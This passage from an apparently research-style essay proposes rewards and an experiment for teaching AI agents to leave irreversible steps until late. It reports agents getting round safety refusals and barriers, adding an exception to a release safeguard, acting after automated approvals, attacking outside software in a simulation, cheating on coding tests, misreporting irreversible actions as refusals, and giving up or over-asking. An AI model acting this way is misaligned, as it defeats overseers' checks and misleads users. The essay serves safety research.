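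To teach the right order, developers would have to score the whole record of the agent's actions. One possible reward is

finished × (required preparation done before the first irreversible step ÷ all required preparation),

where "finished" is 1 if the task is complete and correct and 0 otherwise. If the preparation consists of a backup, the conversion, a comparison of the records and a check of the deletion's target, the agent that does all four first earns 1. The agent that deletes as it goes earns 0 or close to it, and so does the one that never deletes.

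Scoring an agent's whole record is feasible. The Qwen Team found that models sometimes passed coding tests by cheating, for instance by looking up the published solution. It therefore monitored the commands that led to each result, and filtered out badly specified tasks. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. A monitor that can detect an agent looking up the answer should also detect an agent deleting a table before checking the replacement.

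Some companies may already train agents to order their steps this way without describing it. OpenAI writes that it taught Astra "what common sense looks like in agentic environments". That could well include doing the dangerous part last, but OpenAI published no score for this. In its constitution, Anthropic advises Claude to object before a task rather than midway, but this advice doesn't cover how to order the steps.

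### Would the habit carry over?

No company can train an agent on every tool the agent will ever use, so teaching it to leave irreversible steps until late in a task is much more useful if it also does this with new tools.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that some training carries over to new situations. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test with fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

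If planning works the same way, an agent rewarded for the right order only in database migrations might handle migrations well but still email 40,000 customers before checking the text. Teaching the model why irreversible steps belong at the end might generalize to more tasks. This is a guess, because neither result is about the order of steps.

OpenAI has more direct evidence about caution in general, because it built two of its tests after Astra had finished training. In one, a safety check had just refused the agent's request. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. So some of what Astra learned carried over to unfamiliar situations, though it still failed in many runs of the second test.

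The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra hard security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra did worse when it had no rule to follow, which is when an agent most needs a habit of caution.

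OpenAI also repeated its simulation of employees' coding sessions with 54,218 tasks, and the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted to release emergency changes that nobody had reviewed. The last safeguard before this risky step blocked the release. Astra added an exception to the safeguard and tried again instead of stopping.

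In 9.6 per cent of those tasks, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. This could make Astra look better than it is, but its advantage was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning included that possibility.

### What the reward might teach instead

An agent trained to avoid irreversible mistakes may learn to do nothing. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point, a wrong deletion costs *L* points, and even a careful agent deletes the wrong thing with probability *q*. Attempting the task is then worth

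(1 − q) − qL,

while giving up is worth 0. If *q* is 5 per cent, any penalty above 19 points makes giving up the better choice. Developers who set a very large penalty because a lost database is a disaster could end up with an agent that refuses to migrate databases. Paying for care only when the agent also finishes the task removes part of this incentive.

An agent could also learn to ask about everything. Waghmare and Sufi applied their guard to 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. The guard requests approval for steps that might not be exactly reversible and for some that might leak data. It would have interrupted those runs 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. An owner who gets that many requests for harmless work may start approving them unread. An agent that leaves its irreversible steps until the end can reduce the interruptions by asking about all of those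 steps at once.

Asking permission is also useless unless the agent waits for a real answer. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra often tried to get the user's permission (81 per cent), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27 per cent).

The most dangerous result of training would be an agent that treats irreversible steps as reversible. Rewarding an agent for leaving irreversible steps until last requires labeling every tool by how easily its effects can be undone. The obvious source for these labels is the tool's maker, who can mark it as read-only or destructive under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their own five classes for 481 tools. The translated marks differed from their draft labels for 118 tools, and for 33 of those the marks made the tool look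 easier to undo. Some of the draft labels may be wrong, but these are the two best sources, and a reward based on either is unreliable for the tools on which they disagree.

Even a careful label may be wrong in some circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi had classed a tool that saves changes in Git as exactly restorable. When they tested its documented undo procedure during an unfinished merge, the procedure didn't restore the merge. An agent trained on that label would have learned to make such changes early and without checking.

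Training makes labelling errors worse, because it favours whatever earns the most reward. Suppose the shop's agent can delete a table with a dedicated tool, labelled irreversible, or with a general command line that someone has wrongly labelled reversible. The agent is then not penalised for deleting early through the command line, and after enough attempts it may do so routinely. It could also learn to make an empty backup file if the scoring software checks only that a file exists.

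For similar reasons, the score should depend on what the agent did, not on its final message. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 models recognise when they shouldn't act. Some took the irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, so a judge that read only the final message would have given them a good score.

### An experiment on plan order

Researchers could test directly whether training improves the order of steps. They would start from several copies of one model and treat each copy differently:

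| Copy | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Untrained | None |
| Instructed | No training, but a written instruction to prepare and check everything before any irreversible step |
| Result | A reward for a correct final state |
| Avoidance | The same reward, minus a penalty for unauthorised destruction |
| Order | The reward for finished work and early preparation given above |

The tasks could resemble those in StreamBench, the benchmark in *Revisable by Design*, where agents plan events, arrange travel and publish reports in 12 to 15 steps. Its simulated tools are labelled by reversibility, and the share that are reversible can vary from 100% down to 25%. For this experiment, every task would also need at least one irreversible step that the user wants. The prompt should not mention backups, checks or the order of steps, except in the instructed copy.

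The main measure would be the preparation share used in the order copy's reward. Software can calculate this share from the log of tool calls. The researchers should set the list of required preparation in advance so that an agent can't raise its score by adding pointless steps.

The researchers should also measure whether the order helps. Half the tasks could contain a hidden fault, such as addresses that the conversion mangles, and they would count how often the originals survive. In other runs, they could stop the agent at a random moment and measure the lasting damage. They would also record how many tasks each copy finishes and how many questions it asks.

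Two kinds of control task would show whether the agent understands what it is doing. In the first, deleted items go to a trash folder for 30 days, so early deletion does little harm and an agent that prepares elaborately is wasting time. In the second, the irreversible step has to come first. If a password has leaked, for example, the agent should cancel it at once and tidy up afterwards. An agent that delays there has learned to put off anything labelled irreversible, regardless of the harm the delay causes.

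To test whether the habit carries over to unfamiliar tasks, the researchers could train on databases and files and then test on bookings, payments and emails. The most informative comparison would be between the order copy and the avoidance copy. If the order copy prepares more before its first irreversible step, while finishing as many tasks and asking as few questions as the avoidance copy, then rewarding order teaches something that rewarding avoidance doesn't. If the two do equally well, the training companies already have is enough.

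The instructed copy might match them both, as Sol's written policy did for destructive actions. A company could then add a sentence to the agent's instructions instead of paying for the training, at least for users who keep that sentence. A runtime that queues irreversible calls would impose the order on any of the copies.

The experiment would be feasible. Researchers would need about 350 independent runs per copy to distinguish a copy that gets the order right in 60 per cent of runs from one that does so in 70 per cent. This assumes the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The runs would have to cover many different tasks, because 350 attempts at the same migration would mostly measure how the model handles that migration.
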